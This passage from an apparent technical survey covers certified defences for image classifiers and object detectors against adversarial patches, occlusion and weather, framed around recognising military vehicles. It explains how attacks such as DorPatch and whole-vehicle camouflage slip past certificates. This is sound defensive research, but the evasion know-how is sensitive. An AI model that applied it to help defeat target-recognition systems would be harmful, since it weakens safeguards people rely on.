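Norm-ball robustness could do harm in thick fog, and an average over many corruptions would not reveal it. Suppose a dark hull differs from the ground by 0.5 in clear air. At t = 0.05 the difference shrinks to 0.025, which is less than 8/255, the radius of the usual L∞ ball. That ball around the foggy picture then contains the same scene without the vehicle, whereas in clear air only a much larger ball would. A network has to respond to such small differences to recognise faint targets in fog, but norm-ball training teaches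 it to ignore them.

Artificial corruptions are also a limited guide to real weather. A program that whitens a sunny photograph to imitate fog leaves the hard shadows and dry surfaces unchanged, whereas real fog softens the light and wets surfaces. A high score on artificial fog justifies testing on photographs taken in real fog, but cannot replace those tests.

### Raindrops, snow cover, shadows and heat

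Some common changes fall outside all these certificates because modeling them takes too many parameters or requires information about the scene that a single image does not contain.

A raindrop on the camera lens acts as a small lens and shows a distorted view of the scene. Even a crude model needs two numbers for each drop's position and one for its size, so twenty drops take 60 numbers. Moving one drop by a few pixels can hide a different part of the target. Falling rain adds streaks whose positions change from frame to frame.

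Snow on a vehicle covers the surface instead of dimming it. Where the snow settles depends on the slope of each panel and the heat of the engine below, so modeling it requires a 3D model of the vehicle. The snow can also hide the outlines and markings that identify the vehicle, in which case the correct answer may be that the type is unknown.

Robustness to shadows is only partly provable. If a shadow's outline is fixed, its darkness is a single number that multiplies the pixels inside the outline, and linear bounds handle it as easily as uniform fog. But the outline moves with the sun, and as it crosses a pixel, the pixel's value jumps between light and dark, as at the edge of a moving object. Predicting the outline requires knowing the shape of the vehicle and of everything around it. A brightness certificate does not cover shadows, because it assumes that the whole image becomes lighter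 or darker together.

Thermal cameras record heat instead of reflected light. A steel hull and the soil around it warm and cool at different rates, so a vehicle may be brighter than its background in the afternoon and darker before dawn. In between, the two can match and the outline can vanish. In the formula x′ = ax + b, reversing the contrast requires a negative value of a, but a certificate for ±40% contrast covers values of a only down to 0.6.

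A single a and b would not be enough, because the engine deck, tracks and gun barrel each have their own temperature. If someone marked these parts in an image, a verifier could treat each temperature as a separate number, and verifying a small network over a dozen such numbers may be manageable. The range for each temperature would have to come from measurements of the vehicle in use, since an engine that has just stopped looks very different from one that has been cold all night.

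## Patches and partial cover: certified defences for classifiers

An adversarial patch is a printed or displayed pattern that covers a limited region of the scene and is designed to make a network give the wrong output. Fog and exposure alter every pixel according to a formula, whereas a patch can alter its own region in any way but leaves the rest of the image unchanged. Certified patch defences use the unchanged part to determine the label, whatever the patch contains.

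### The patch perturbation set

The perturbation set of an image x contains every image that matches x outside one region of limited size:

$$S(x) = \{x' : \text{for some allowed region } P,\; x'_i = x_i \text{ for every pixel } i \text{ outside } P\}.$$

The pixels inside P can take any values. Most studies use images of 224 × 224 pixels and a patch of 32 × 32 pixels, which covers about 2% of the image and has 193 × 193 = 37,249 possible positions. *PatchCleanser* (Xiang, Mahloujifar and Mittal, 2021) assumes an adversary who freely chooses the patch's position and content and knows every detail of the network and the defence. The defender needs to know only an upper limit on the patch's size.

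That limit is in pixels, so the physical size it covers depends on how large the vehicle appears in the image. If a vehicle 7 m long fills the width of the image, 32 pixels correspond to 1 m, and the certificate covers a panel one metre square. If the vehicle fills half the width, the same certificate covers a panel two metres square. As the camera approaches, a poster takes up more pixels and can exceed the limit.

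A patch of 1,024 pixels changes up to 3,072 colour values, so an L0 ball of radius 3,072 contains every patched image. It also contains images in which the 1,024 altered pixels are scattered, for instance one in every 7-by-7 block. These images have no large untouched region for a defence to rely on, which makes the L0 ball much harder to certify.

L∞ balls are also a poor fit, because a patch can turn a black pixel white, a distance of 1, and a ball of that radius contains every possible image. The usual ball of radius 8/255 allows faint changes everywhere, whereas the patch set allows none outside P. A patch certificate therefore doesn't cover a slight brightening of the whole scene. It covers a glowing display that lights the armour around it only if the tester makes P large enough to include the lit area.

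### Interval bounds and voting

Chiang and colleagues published the first certified patch defence in 2020, using the interval method. Every pixel inside P gets the range 0 to 1, every other pixel keeps its exact value, and the ranges pass through the network. Ranges this wide quickly become useless unless special training limits their growth, and that training takes a lot of computation. On CIFAR-10, with a patch on 2.4% of the image, Xiang and colleagues list a standard accuracy of 47.8% and a certified accuracy of 30.8% for this method. They describe it as computationally infeasible on ImageNet.

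De-randomized smoothing, which Levine and Feizi introduced the same year, classifies many small pieces of the image separately and returns the most common label. Ordinary randomized smoothing instead takes the most common label over a random sample of noisy copies. Because de-randomized smoothing counts every piece on a fixed list, its certificate has no statistical error.

Let Δ be the largest number of pieces one patch can touch. In the worst case, the patch switches Δ votes from the winner to the runner-up, so the label is safe if the winner leads by more than 2Δ votes. For example, the pieces might be vertical strips 19 pixels wide, one starting at each of the 224 columns and wrapping round at the edge. A patch 32 pixels wide touches 32 + 19 − 1 = 50 of them. A certificate then requires a lead of more than 100 votes, which means at least 163 of the 224 if all the others go to one rival.

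This approach loses accuracy because each vote uses less than a tenth of the image. A strip from a photo of a vehicle may show only part of a wheel, or only grass. PatchGuard applies the same principle inside the network. Each internal feature depends on a small part of the image, and PatchGuard combines the features in a way that limits the influence of any small group of them. This restriction also reduces accuracy. Later voting defences use vision transformers, which divide an image into blocks and remain more accurate when most blocks are missing.

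The table shows results on ImageNet with a 32-pixel patch. The figures for the smoothed vision transformer and ViP come from *MRCert* (Zhou, Wei and colleagues, 2026), and the others come from Xiang and colleagues.

| Defence | Standard accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| De-randomized smoothing | 44.4% | 14.0% |
| PatchGuard | 54.6% | 26.0% |
| Smoothed vision transformer | 69.3% | 38.3% |
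| ViP, voting version | 70.8% | 41.4% |
| PatchCleanser | 83.9% | 62.1% |

PatchCleanser's certified accuracy is higher than PatchGuard's standard accuracy. PatchCleanser's standard accuracy is within one percentage point of the 84.8% that its underlying transformer reaches with no defence.

### Double masking

PatchCleanser gives the network almost the whole image, with one or two squares blanked out at a time. Its standard set has 36 masks in a six-by-six grid. For a 32-pixel patch, each mask is 64 pixels wide and starts at most 33 pixels after its neighbour. A patch that starts within the first 33 pixels of a mask, both horizontally and vertically, lies entirely under it, so at least one mask completely covers the patch wherever it is in the image.

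To label an image, PatchCleanser follows three steps:

1. It runs the network with each of the 36 masks in turn. If all 36 labels agree, it returns that label.
2. Otherwise, it looks at each mask whose label differs from the most common one. It keeps that mask in place and adds each of the 36 masks as a second one. If all 36 of these labels agree, it returns that label.
3. If no mask passes the test in step 2, it returns the most common label from step 1.

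An image is certified if the network labels the clean version correctly under every pair of masks. The 36 masks form 36 × 35 / 2 = 630 pairs of different masks, plus 36 pairs that use the same mask twice, so checking an image takes 666 network runs.

In the proof, an adversary adds a patch to a tank picture that meets this condition. Some mask M covers the patch. With M in place, the patched and clean pictures are identical, so the network gives both the same label.

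- Step 1 cannot return a wrong label. With M alone the label is "tank", so if all 36 labels agree, they are all "tank".
- Step 2 cannot return a wrong label either. If some mask N gives "lorry", the procedure will at some point add M as the second mask. That hides the patch and gives "tank", so the labels for N do not all agree on "lorry".
- Step 3 could return "lorry" only if "lorry" were the most common label. But then M would be one of the dissenting masks, and step 2 would test it. Every pair that includes M hides the patch and gives "tank", so the procedure would have returned "tank" before reaching step 3.

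The argument works for any classifier, however large or irregular, that always gives the same label to the same pixels. It needs no bounds on the network's arithmetic, so it avoids the rounding errors that undermine some Lipschitz certificates.

On a clean image the 36 labels usually agree, so step 1 is enough. With a vision transformer this took about 0.67 seconds per image on one graphics card. Using fewer, larger masks cut the time to 0.08 seconds but lowered certified accuracy to 44.3%. Xiang and colleagues suggest that a video system could run the defence on only some frames.

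Certified accuracy also depends on how easy the classes are to tell apart. For the 2% patch, it is 96.4% on ImageNette, a set of ten easily distinguished ImageNet classes, and 62.1% on all thousand classes. It would probably be lower on ten types of armoured vehicle than on ImageNette, because the differences between the vehicles are often confined to small areas that a mask can hide.

### A faster method without a complete proof

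*CertMask* (Lyu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports much higher accuracy from a single round of masking. For a 2% patch on ImageNet, its standard accuracy is 84.5% and its certified accuracy is 75.5%. For a 2.4% patch on CIFAR-10, the figures are 98.8% and 96.4%. CertMask arranges its masks so that six of them cover any possible patch. If the classifier gives every masked image the same label, CertMask returns that label. If the labels differ, it returns the one that appears exactly six times, or the most common label if none does.

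The theorems in the paper prove that the masks cover the patch, but not that this vote returns the right label. As a counterexample, take 48-pixel masks and a 32-pixel patch, for which the paper's formula gives 42 × 28 = 1,176 masks. Six of them hide the patch and give "tank", the right label. If the patch produces "lorry" under 1,169 of the others and "tank" under the last one, "tank" has seven votes. No label then has exactly six, so the rule returns "lorry". A real patch might not produce these votes, but a certificate has to rule them out.

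The formula also makes the claimed time saving doubtful. A single round of 1,176 runs is far more than the 36 that PatchCleanser usually needs on a clean image, and close to its worst case of 36 + 35 × 36 = 1,296.

Lyu and colleagues compare CertMask with an improved training method for PatchCleanser-style masking. On ImageNet, that method has a standard accuracy of 82.4% and a certified accuracy of 64.9% for the 2% patch. Unless someone proves that CertMask's vote is sound, 64.9% is the safer figure for what a defence can guarantee.

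### Raising an alarm instead of restoring the label

PatchCleanser offers certified recovery, a proof that the defence returns the correct label despite any patch of the assumed kind. Certified detection is a weaker guarantee. The defence must raise an alarm whenever a patch would change the predicted label, but it need not recover the correct one.

Detection needs only one round of masking. The system compares the label of the unmasked image with the labels under all the masks and raises an alarm if any differ. If the clean image keeps its correct label under every mask, no patch can cause an undetected error, because the mask that covers the patch restores the correct label, which differs from the false one. In tests by Xiang and colleagues, an earlier detection defence called Minority Reports reached a certified accuracy of up to 74.3% for the 2% patch on ImageNet.

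An adversary can still trigger the alarm at will. This does little harm if a person can check the image, though many alarms would overload them. In an unattended system, a patch that always triggers the alarm prevents recognition just as one that causes a misclassification would.

Clean images can also trigger alarms, and certified accuracy does not count these false alarms. The problem is clearest in HiCert, a detection defence that Zhou, Wei and colleagues (2025) present in *Toward Patch Robustness Certification and Detection for Deep Learning Systems*. The simple rule cannot certify an image if even one mask causes a wrong label. HiCert can if the network's confidence in every such wrong label is below a threshold τ. But besides raising an alarm when labels differ, it also raises one when the confidence for any masked view is below τ.

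The proof again uses the mask that covers the patch, since the patched and clean images are identical under it. If the classifier labels the masked image correctly, that label differs from the adversary's false label and triggers the alarm. If it labels the image incorrectly, its confidence is below τ, so the label triggers the alarm even if it matches the adversary's.

The next table gives ImageNet results for a 32-pixel patch and a network with 82.5% standard accuracy. The last column shows the share of all test images that are classified correctly, have a certificate, and raise no alarm when clean.

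| Alarm rule | Certified accuracy | Correctly labelled clean images that raise an alarm | Correct, certified and silent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any difference in label | 69.3% | 16.0% | 69.3% |
| HiCert, τ = 0.5 | 77.9% | 25.6% | 61.4% |
| HiCert, τ = 0.8 | 82.0% | 48.6% | 42.4% |
| HiCert, τ = 0.9 | 82.4% | 83.4% | 13.7% |

Certified accuracy rises with τ because the alarm sounds more often. An alarm that sounded on every image would certify them all but be useless. The simple rule is the best of the four by the measure in the last column.

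HiCert has an advantage when a missed attack is much worse than a false alarm. At τ = 0.8, 97.5% of the clean images that raise no alarm have the correct label, compared with 91.3% under the simple rule. HiCert can also protect images that the network already misclassifies. Some earlier defences guarantee an alarm only when a patch changes the label. If the network already labels a tank as a lorry, and the masked views disagree enough to raise an alarm, an adversary can stop the alarm by adding a patch that makes the network label every view "lorry". At τ = 0.8, HiCert rules this out for about two-thirds of the misclassified ImageNet images.

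The same team had earlier addressed the adversary's ability to trigger alarms. *CrossCert* (Zhou, Wei and colleagues, 2024) runs a masking defence and a voting defence side by side. It returns the label from the masking defence, and raises an alarm if the two defences disagree or if the masking defence does not reach a label in its first two steps. If both defences certify a clean image with the same label, no patch of the assumed size can change the label or set off the alarm.

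An unattended system needs this stronger guarantee. In its best settings, CrossCert provides it for 44.68% of ImageNet images, 78.75% of CIFAR-10 images and 52.50% of images in CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with a hundred classes. For detection alone, with a 32-pixel patch on ImageNet, CrossCert's standard accuracy is 81.7% and its certified accuracy is 64.8%.

### Images that already carry a patch

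All the certified accuracies above come from clean test images with known labels. Xiang and colleagues state that they do not aim to guarantee the answer for an individual image in the wild. An operator in the field may receive an image that already has a patch in it, and would want to know whether the classifier's label for that image is reliable.

In principle, a certificate can guarantee that a patched image gets the same label as the clean scene. It would have to prove that the label stays the same however one region of the incoming image is altered. Replacing the patch with the original pixels is one such alteration, so the proof would cover the clean scene.

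Zhou and colleagues (2026) prove that PatchCleanser and similar defences cannot issue such a certificate after a successful attack. Without a known true label, the check requires every masked view to get the same label as the unmasked image. A successful patch changes the unmasked image's label, but the mask that covers the patch restores the original one, so the check always fails. PatchCleanser may still return the right label, but without proof that it is right.

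If the labels under pairs of masks disagree with the unmasked label, MRCert searches for a single mask whose label stays the same when any two more masks are added, and returns that label. It issues a certificate if the label also stays the same when any three more are added. If a clean image keeps its label under every combination of four masks, it has round-trip certification, meaning that the clean image and all its patched versions receive the same label and a certificate. This is guaranteed because the patched and clean images are identical once a mask covers the patch, and adding any three more masks leaves the label unchanged.

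The table shows results for clean ImageNet images. PatchCURE is a faster successor to PatchCleanser, and VOT is the voting half of CrossCert.

| Defence | Patch width | Standard accuracy | Certified accuracy | Round-trip certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MRCert | 16 pixels | 81.3% | 57.8% | 38.7% |
| PatchCURE | 16 pixels | 81.6% | 63.5% | impossible |
| VOT | 16 pixels | 71.4% | 50.9% | 30.5% |
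| MRCert | 32 pixels | 81.3% | 39.5% | 15.6% |
| PatchCURE | 32 pixels | 81.4% | 53.4% | impossible |
| VOT | 32 pixels | 71.4% | 41.2% | 12.1% |

Requiring the label to survive four masks is demanding. With PatchCleanser's 64-pixel masks, four of them could hide a third of the picture.

Zhou and colleagues also attacked 500 ImageNet images. With 32-pixel patches, the undefended network classified none correctly. PatchCURE recovered the correct label for 62.2% of the images but certified none. MRCert recovered 49.0% and certified half of those, 24.8% of the total. PatchCURE is the better choice for a user who wants the best guess, while MRCert suits a system that acts on its own only when it has a certificate.

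An MRCert certificate holds only if every incoming image is either clean or altered by a single patch of the assumed size. It proves only that the prediction matches the label for the clean scene, and that label may be wrong.

### When one mask is not enough

The basic proof fails if the vehicle carries a second poster, because a single mask may no longer cover everything the adversary changed. PatchCleanser can handle two patches by using pairs of masks in place of single masks, but the certificate then requires the classifier to give the correct label under every combination of up to four masks. With 36 masks, there are 66,711 combinations, compared with 666 for a single patch.

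Xiang and colleagues tested this on 500 images from each data set. On ImageNet, certified accuracy was 45.8% for two patches of 1% each and 63.2% for one patch of 2%, although the total area is the same. On CIFAR-10, it was 76.6% for two patches and 91.2% for one. According to Zhou and colleagues, neither PatchCURE nor VOT can certify any ImageNet-sized image against two larger patches of 48 by 48 pixels each.

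Square masks designed for a square patch may not cover a long thin strip of the same area. PatchCleanser needs masks of six shapes to cover every rectangle of up to 1% of the image, from a square of 22 by 22 pixels to a single line across the frame. Its certified accuracy on ImageNet then falls from 68.2%, for a 1% square, to 49.8%.

PatchCleanser's guarantees weaken gradually as a single patch grows. For a patch of 64 by 64 pixels, or 8% of the image, certified accuracy on ImageNet is 46.1%. At 112 by 112 pixels, a quarter of the image, it is still 20.5%. Overestimating the patch size is fairly safe because it mainly lowers certified accuracy, but if the real patch is bigger than the estimate, the proof no longer applies.

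No defence can overcome a further limit, which arises when the correct label depends on something small enough for a patch to cover. Two photographs of the same pickup truck might be identical except that one shows a machine gun mounted on the back. If the gun fits within the region a patch is allowed to cover, each photograph is a patched version of the other. A recovery defence that certified both would have to give them the same label, so at least one certified label would be wrong. A detection defence that certifies the armed truck must raise an alarm on the clean photograph of the unarmed one whenever it labels that photograph correctly.

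This problem arises whenever a small feature distinguishes the target from something else, or when the whole target is small. A vehicle that covers 1% of the frame can disappear under a 2% patch, so these certificates suit close crops better than wide scenes. Finding vehicles in a wide scene is the task of object detectors, which need different certificates.

The most serious challenge to masking defences comes from attacks outside the patch set. DorPatch, which He and colleagues presented at the NDSS security conference in 2024, spreads its pattern over the image instead of filling one block, so it still works when masks hide parts of it. The network then gives the same wrong label under every pair of masks. PatchCleanser returns that label, and a check that compares the masked views with each other certifies it.

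PatchCleanser's theorem covers only patches that fit under one mask, so DorPatch does not refute it. As with the spoofed norm-ball certificates described earlier, the attack goes outside the set of perturbations the designers had in mind and produces a mathematically valid certificate for a wrong label. MRCert's extra masks would not restore the guarantee, because it too assumes a single compact patch. An adversary who can paint a whole vehicle need not keep the pattern in one place, and camouflage that covers the entire surface is even further from that assumption.

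### Tree trunks, foliage and netting

A patch certificate holds for any content within the allowed region, including content that nobody designed to deceive. It covers a tree trunk, signpost, crate or soldier hiding part of a vehicle just as it covers a printed pattern, provided the object fits within that region.

A trunk is tall and thin, so the masks should be too. Twenty vertical masks, each 20 pixels wide, are enough to cover a trunk up to 10 pixels wide that runs the full height of a 224-pixel image. They form 210 pairs, counting each mask paired with itself, and a pair hides at most 18% of the image. A tester who wants to cover either a trunk or a 32-pixel square can add PatchCleanser's 36 masks, which gives 56 masks and 1,596 pairs.

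A tree trunk and an adversarial patch together count as two patches, so one-patch certificates from photographs taken in the open don't cover a patched vehicle behind a tree. The tester would need either the weaker two-patch certificates or test photographs that already include trees.

Allowing for any content is stricter than necessary when the only concern is natural cover such as bark, which is not designed to fool the network. If the hidden area always looks the same, such as a plain grey block of 32 by 32 pixels, the tester can try all 37,249 positions, and this exhaustive test is itself a proof for that block. The radar tests described earlier, which erase part of the target, could become proofs in the same way if they included every position.

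Trying every case is impossible when the colour or brightness of the cover can vary continuously. OccRob, which Guo and colleagues published in 2023, instead expresses the occlusion as extra layers in front of the network, much as semantic verification does for brightness. It then passes the combined network to an existing verifier, which searches for a proof or a counterexample. The hidden area can be one uniform colour or can vary within set limits. The certificate applies to the network itself, with no masking or voting at run time. Guo and colleagues prove that the verification problem is NP-complete, and their experiments use small networks for handwritten digits and traffic signs. PatchCleanser works with much larger networks because it only has to run them.

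Foliage and camouflage netting fall outside the patch set even when they hide less of the vehicle than a tree trunk would. Leaves are scattered all over the vehicle, so the smallest rectangle containing them may cover the whole of it, and a mask of that size would leave nothing to recognise. Describing each leaf separately would take too many numbers, as with raindrops on a lens.

A single, particular net is easier to check. A tester could photograph it, superimpose it on pictures of the vehicle, and test every combination of horizontal and vertical whole-pixel shifts. Shifts of up to 20 pixels either way take 41 × 41 = 1,681 runs per picture. The resulting proof covers only that net with those folds. If the crew hangs it differently, the gaps move and the tester has to repeat the checks.

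## Finding a target instead of labelling an image: certificates for object detectors

For each image, an object detector returns a list of boxes, each with four coordinates, a class label and a confidence between 0 and 1. It drops every box whose confidence is below a chosen threshold.

Detectors can miss real objects or report objects that are not there. Recall is the share of real objects that a detector finds, and precision is the share of its boxes that are correct. Lowering the confidence threshold usually raises recall and lowers precision, so researchers often report average precision, which averages precision over different levels of recall.

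A hiding attack, which makes a detector miss an object, is easier than an attack on a classifier. A classifier must output a class for every image, but a detector can validly return no boxes, so the patch only has to push the confidence of the correct boxes below the threshold.

The defender's task is also harder. In a wide scene, one of PatchCleanser's masks can cover a small vehicle completely, so predictions differ between masked views even when nobody has attacked the image. A detector defence can instead accept a box that appears in any one view. This protects recall but also gives an attacker many chances to add false boxes with a patch.

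### How little a surviving box guarantees

In tests of detectors, a box usually counts as correct if it has the right label and overlaps the true box enough. The standard measure of overlap is intersection over union (IoU), the area the two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. A common requirement is an IoU of at least 0.5.

Xiang, Valtchanov and colleagues (2022), in *ObjectSeeker*, certify a weaker property. Let b be the true box around an object. Their certificate is a proof that, whatever the patch contains, the output includes a box b′ with

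$$\frac{|b \cap b'|}{|b|} > T,$$

where |b| is the area of b. The left side is the share of the object's box that b′ covers, and boxes with different labels count as having no overlap. The main results use T = 0, so any overlap at all is enough.

Suppose a tank's true box is 200 by 100 pixels in an image of 620 by 620 pixels. The table shows four boxes that a detector might return, all labelled "tank".

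| Returned box | IoU | Share of the tank's box covered | Correct at IoU 0.5 | Satisfies the certificate at T = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match | 1.00 | 100% | yes | yes |
| Right size, 60 pixels too far left | 0.54 | 70% | yes | yes |
| Right size, overlapping only a 10 × 10 corner | 0.003 | 0.5% | no | yes |
| The whole image | 0.05 | 100% | no | yes |

The last two boxes would be useless for aiming. Even the second box is off by about 2 m if the tank is 7 m long.

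The certificate doesn't guarantee a correct count of targets either. If two tanks stand close together and their boxes overlap, one returned box can satisfy the certificates for both. In a version that ignores labels, a box around a neighbouring lorry can satisfy the certificate for a tank.

Certified recall is the share of real objects that have such a certificate. It does not limit false detections, so a patch that makes the detector report a tank in an empty field does not violate any certificate.

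### DetectorGuard: an alarm for unexplained objects

The first provable defence against hiding attacks was *DetectorGuard* (2021), by Xiang and Mittal. It runs an ordinary detector alongside a classifier with a certified patch defence. The classifier is run on many small windows of the image and marks those that seem to contain an object. If the detector has drawn no box on a marked area, DetectorGuard raises an alarm. Otherwise it returns the detector's boxes.

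DetectorGuard certifies an object if no allowed patch can stop its classifier from marking part of that object. The patch may still remove the detector's box, but DetectorGuard then raises an alarm because no box covers the mark. The classifier only distinguishes objects from background, so the certificate does not cover labels.

The method depends on how good the robust classifier is. When the classifier marks an empty area, the system raises a false alarm, and when it misses an object, there is no certificate for that object. In tests with the YOLOR detector, Xiang and colleagues measured false alarms on 5.2% of unaltered images from PASCAL VOC, a benchmark with 20 kinds of everyday object, and on 2.4% of those from COCO, which has 80 kinds.

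### ObjectSeeker: hiding half the image at a time

ObjectSeeker does without the robust classifier and works with any detector. It does not need to know the size or shape of the patch, although a tester has to specify both to compute a certificate. It has four steps:

1. It runs the detector on the whole image and keeps the resulting boxes, called base boxes.
2. It draws 30 vertical and 30 horizontal lines at even intervals. For each line, it blanks out one side of the image and runs the detector on the other, then does the reverse. This gives 120 masked images.
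3. It drops a box found in a masked image if more than 60% of that box lies inside a base box with the same label.
4. It merges the remaining boxes that largely coincide and adds them to the base boxes.

In the 620-pixel image, the lines are 20 pixels apart, and a square patch covering 1% of the image is 62 pixels wide. If the patch is next to the tank, a line can separate the two, so a mask can blank out the patch and leave the whole tank visible. If the patch is in the middle of the tank, the best masks leave only the first or last 60 pixels of the tank's 200-pixel length, so the detector has to recognise the tank from 30% of its length.

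Suppose it does, and returns a box of 60 by 100 pixels around the visible end. The patch cannot affect this box, because the mask covers the patch completely. Only step 3 can remove the box, and only if a base box with the same label covers more than 60% of it, or 3,600 pixels. That base box would then cover more than 18% of the tank. Merging in step 4 never reduces the overlap, so the output always includes a "tank" box covering at least that much of the tank. If the masked box also includes some ground, the guaranteed share is smaller. To compute a certificate, the tester repeats this check for every position of the patch.

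The proof still allows a patch to make the detector report one "tank" box around the entire image. Every smaller "tank" box lies inside it, so step 3 drops them all and the operator learns only that there is a tank somewhere. Xiang and colleagues acknowledge this weakness. They also point out that a defence like DetectorGuard could meet the same guarantee by replacing every alarm with an image-sized box for each class. Such a system would do badly only on unaltered images that would have triggered a false alarm.

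They therefore developed a variant that certifies an IoU above 0.5, but only for patches far from the object. With YOLOR, its certified recall is 48.3% on PASCAL VOC and 37.8% on COCO.

### When the patch is on the target

The next table shows certified recall at T = 0 for one square patch covering 1% of the image, again with YOLOR. A patch counts as far if it is more than 10% of the image's height and width away from the object, on the object if any part of it falls inside the object's box, and near otherwise. Xiang and colleagues set the detectors to find 80% of the objects in unaltered PASCAL VOC images and 60% of the objects in unaltered COCO images.

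| Images and defence | Patch far | Patch near | Patch on the object |
|---|---|---|---|
| PASCAL VOC, DetectorGuard | 32.7% | 25.1% | 12.0% |
| PASCAL VOC, ObjectSeeker, any label | 61.9% | 49.8% | 21.5% |
| PASCAL VOC, ObjectSeeker, correct label | 58.9% | 46.7% | 18.0% |
| COCO, DetectorGuard | 13.7% | 8.0% | 3.0% |
| COCO, ObjectSeeker, any label | 44.6% | 31.8% | 18.1% |
| COCO, ObjectSeeker, correct label | 41.5% | 28.8% | 15.5% |

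For a military vehicle, the last column matters most, because a crew can attach a panel to its own vehicle. A patch on the object is the hardest case, so certified recall is the same for a patch that may be anywhere. With a detector based on a Swin transformer, ObjectSeeker's certified recall on PASCAL VOC with correct labels is higher but falls just as steeply, from 68.0% to 22.5%.

Part of the fall is unavoidable, because 47.2% of the objects in COCO cover less than 1% of the image, and a 1% patch can hide many of them completely. Vehicles in wide aerial scenes are often smaller still. In a frame of 1,920 by 1,080 pixels, a vehicle 100 pixels long and 40 wide covers about 0.2% of the image. A square patch covering 1% is 144 pixels wide, which corresponds to a panel about 10 m wide if the vehicle is 7 m long.

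A tester could assume a more realistic 1 m panel, which is 14 pixels wide, but the standard masks are too coarse for it. Thirty lines across such a frame are about 62 pixels apart, so blanking out even a small patch can remove most of the vehicle. The tester would have to draw more lines, which takes more detector runs, or divide the frame into smaller images first.

The shape of the patch matters less. For rectangular patches covering 1% of the image, from long horizontal strips to tall vertical ones, certified recall on PASCAL VOC varies only between 16.8% and 21.3% when the patch is on the object. When the patch doesn't touch the object, certified recall barely changes even if the patch grows to 10% of the image.

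Two patches are much harder to certify against than one. Xiang and colleagues tried two patches of 0.5% each on 200 PASCAL VOC images and report certified recalls of 51.7% for patches far from the object, 24.6% for patches near it and 5.1% for patches on it. These figures are optimistic estimates rather than proofs, because checking every pair of positions would have taken too long. The team checked only one pair in 2,500, and an unchecked pair could still defeat the detector.

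On unaltered PASCAL VOC images, ObjectSeeker lowers YOLOR's average precision only slightly, from 94.3% to 92.9%. Its main drawback is the amount of computation, since each image takes 121 detector runs. The masked images can be processed in parallel, however, and with eight graphics cards and some further optimisations, the system can process 25 PASCAL VOC images a second.

### Which kinds of object are present

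Sometimes it is enough to know whether a scene contains a tank. A multi-label classifier returns a yes or no for each class, without bounding boxes. *PatchDEMUX* (Jacob, Xiang and Mittal, 2025) certifies such classifiers by treating each class as a separate yes-or-no question and applying an existing patch defence, such as PatchCleanser, to each.

Suppose a photograph contains a tank and a lorry, and the possible classes are tank, lorry, car and bus. PatchCleanser certifies its "yes" for tank and its "no" for car, but not its answers for lorry and bus. Under any single patch of the assumed size, the system still reports the tank, and at worst it misses the lorry and falsely reports a bus. Its precision and recall on this image are therefore both at least 50%.

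These bounds can be too pessimistic because they combine the worst case for each class. If a patch can suppress "tank" only from the left of the image and "lorry" only from the right, one patch cannot suppress both. Jacob and colleagues use such conflicts between positions to tighten the bounds.

| Images | Average precision, undefended | Average precision, PatchDEMUX | Certified average precision |
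|---|---|---|---|
| COCO | 91.1% | 85.3% | 44.9% |
| PASCAL VOC | 96.1% | 92.6% | 56.0% |

PatchDEMUX's certified figures cannot be compared with ObjectSeeker's because they concern classes, not individual objects. Unlike ObjectSeeker, PatchDEMUX limits false reports, but its output is the same for one tank as for ten and does not include their positions.

### Defences that score higher without a proof

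Most patch defences for detectors are empirical, with test results but no proof. Zheng, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors*, compared nine of them with DetectorGuard and ObjectSeeker. They used 13 attack methods against 11 detectors to produce 94 types of patch, applied the patches to 94,000 images, and measured how well each detector still found people.

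The comparison with the certified defences uses patches from one attack, T-SEA. The table gives average precision for people at an IoU of 0.5, with the YOLOv3 detector and one, two or three patches.

| Defence | How it works | 1 patch | 2 patches | 3 patches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 32.2% | 29.8% | 27.1% |
| NutNet | generative model | 87.4% | 84.0% | 82.1% |
| NAPGuard | trained patch detector | 87.4% | 85.2% | 83.1% |
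| PAD | outlines and removes patches | 86.6% | 80.2% | 81.3% |
| LGS | smooths abrupt pixel changes | 78.4% | 74.8% | 72.6% |
| Zmask | looks for over-active features | 77.5% | 75.4% | 71.3% |
| Adyolo | trained patch detector | 71.1% | 67.4% | 63.8% |
| DIFFender | generative model | 69.4% | 67.2% | 68.0% |
| ObjectSeeker | certified | 69.2% | 68.9% | – |
| DetectorGuard | certified | 68.5% | 68.3% | – |
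| Jedi | looks for unusually complex regions | 68.4% | 64.2% | 62.4% |
| SAC | outlines and removes patches | 61.9% | 58.5% | 57.3% |

The best empirical defences beat the certified ones by about 18 percentage points, but ObjectSeeker, a certified defence, outperformed four of the nine empirical defences against two patches. When the detector was Faster R-CNN, it outperformed four of them even against one patch.

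These results don't contradict the certificates, because the table shows performance against one family of patches, whereas certified recall is a lower bound for every patch of a given size. A defence can do well in the test and fail against other patches. In another of the team's tests, SAC had an average precision of 51.8% against T-SEA patches but only 4.2% against patches from an attack called AdvCloak. A user could not have predicted this weakness from the T-SEA result. Retraining SAC on the team's dataset raised its average precision against AdvCloak patches to 71.3%, although the dataset contains none of them.

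The patches in the table were also designed to fool only the detector. Zheng and colleagues separately tested adaptive attacks, which target the defence as well. These attacks bypassed SAC easily, but PAD resisted them well, probably because its large segmentation model is difficult to optimise against. However, PAD needs about 30 seconds per image, which rules it out for video.

The test also has a stricter measure of success than ObjectSeeker's proof, requiring an IoU of at least 0.5 where the proof accepts any overlap. An oversized merged box can therefore satisfy the certificate and still count as an error in the test, which may explain part of ObjectSeeker's low score.

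The test results still matter to a user. A certified recall of 18% leaves most objects without a guarantee, and measured performance is the only evidence for those. The certificate also assumes an adversary who can set every pixel in the patch exactly, which printing and changing light make impossible. An opponent who printed a panel months ago, without knowing which defence it would face, may be closer to the attacker in the test than to this worst case.

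A developer could use an empirical defence and ObjectSeeker together, with the empirical defence inside the detector and ObjectSeeker around it. ObjectSeeker's proof would still hold if the detector always gives the same output for the same image. The developer would need to measure certified recall separately for the combination, since the inner defence might mistake the blanked-out half of the image for a patch.

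Tests with printed patches are a further reason to be cautious about digital scores. Zheng and colleagues photographed 30 types of patch at distances of up to 9 m, in varying light and from different angles. The patches did less damage at greater distances. All the defences were weakest when the camera was within 30° of head-on, where average precision was 30% to 50% lower than at other angles. PAD, one of the best defences in the digital tests, did worse than many of the others here because it tended to mistake people for patches and remove them.

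### Proofs about small pixel changes

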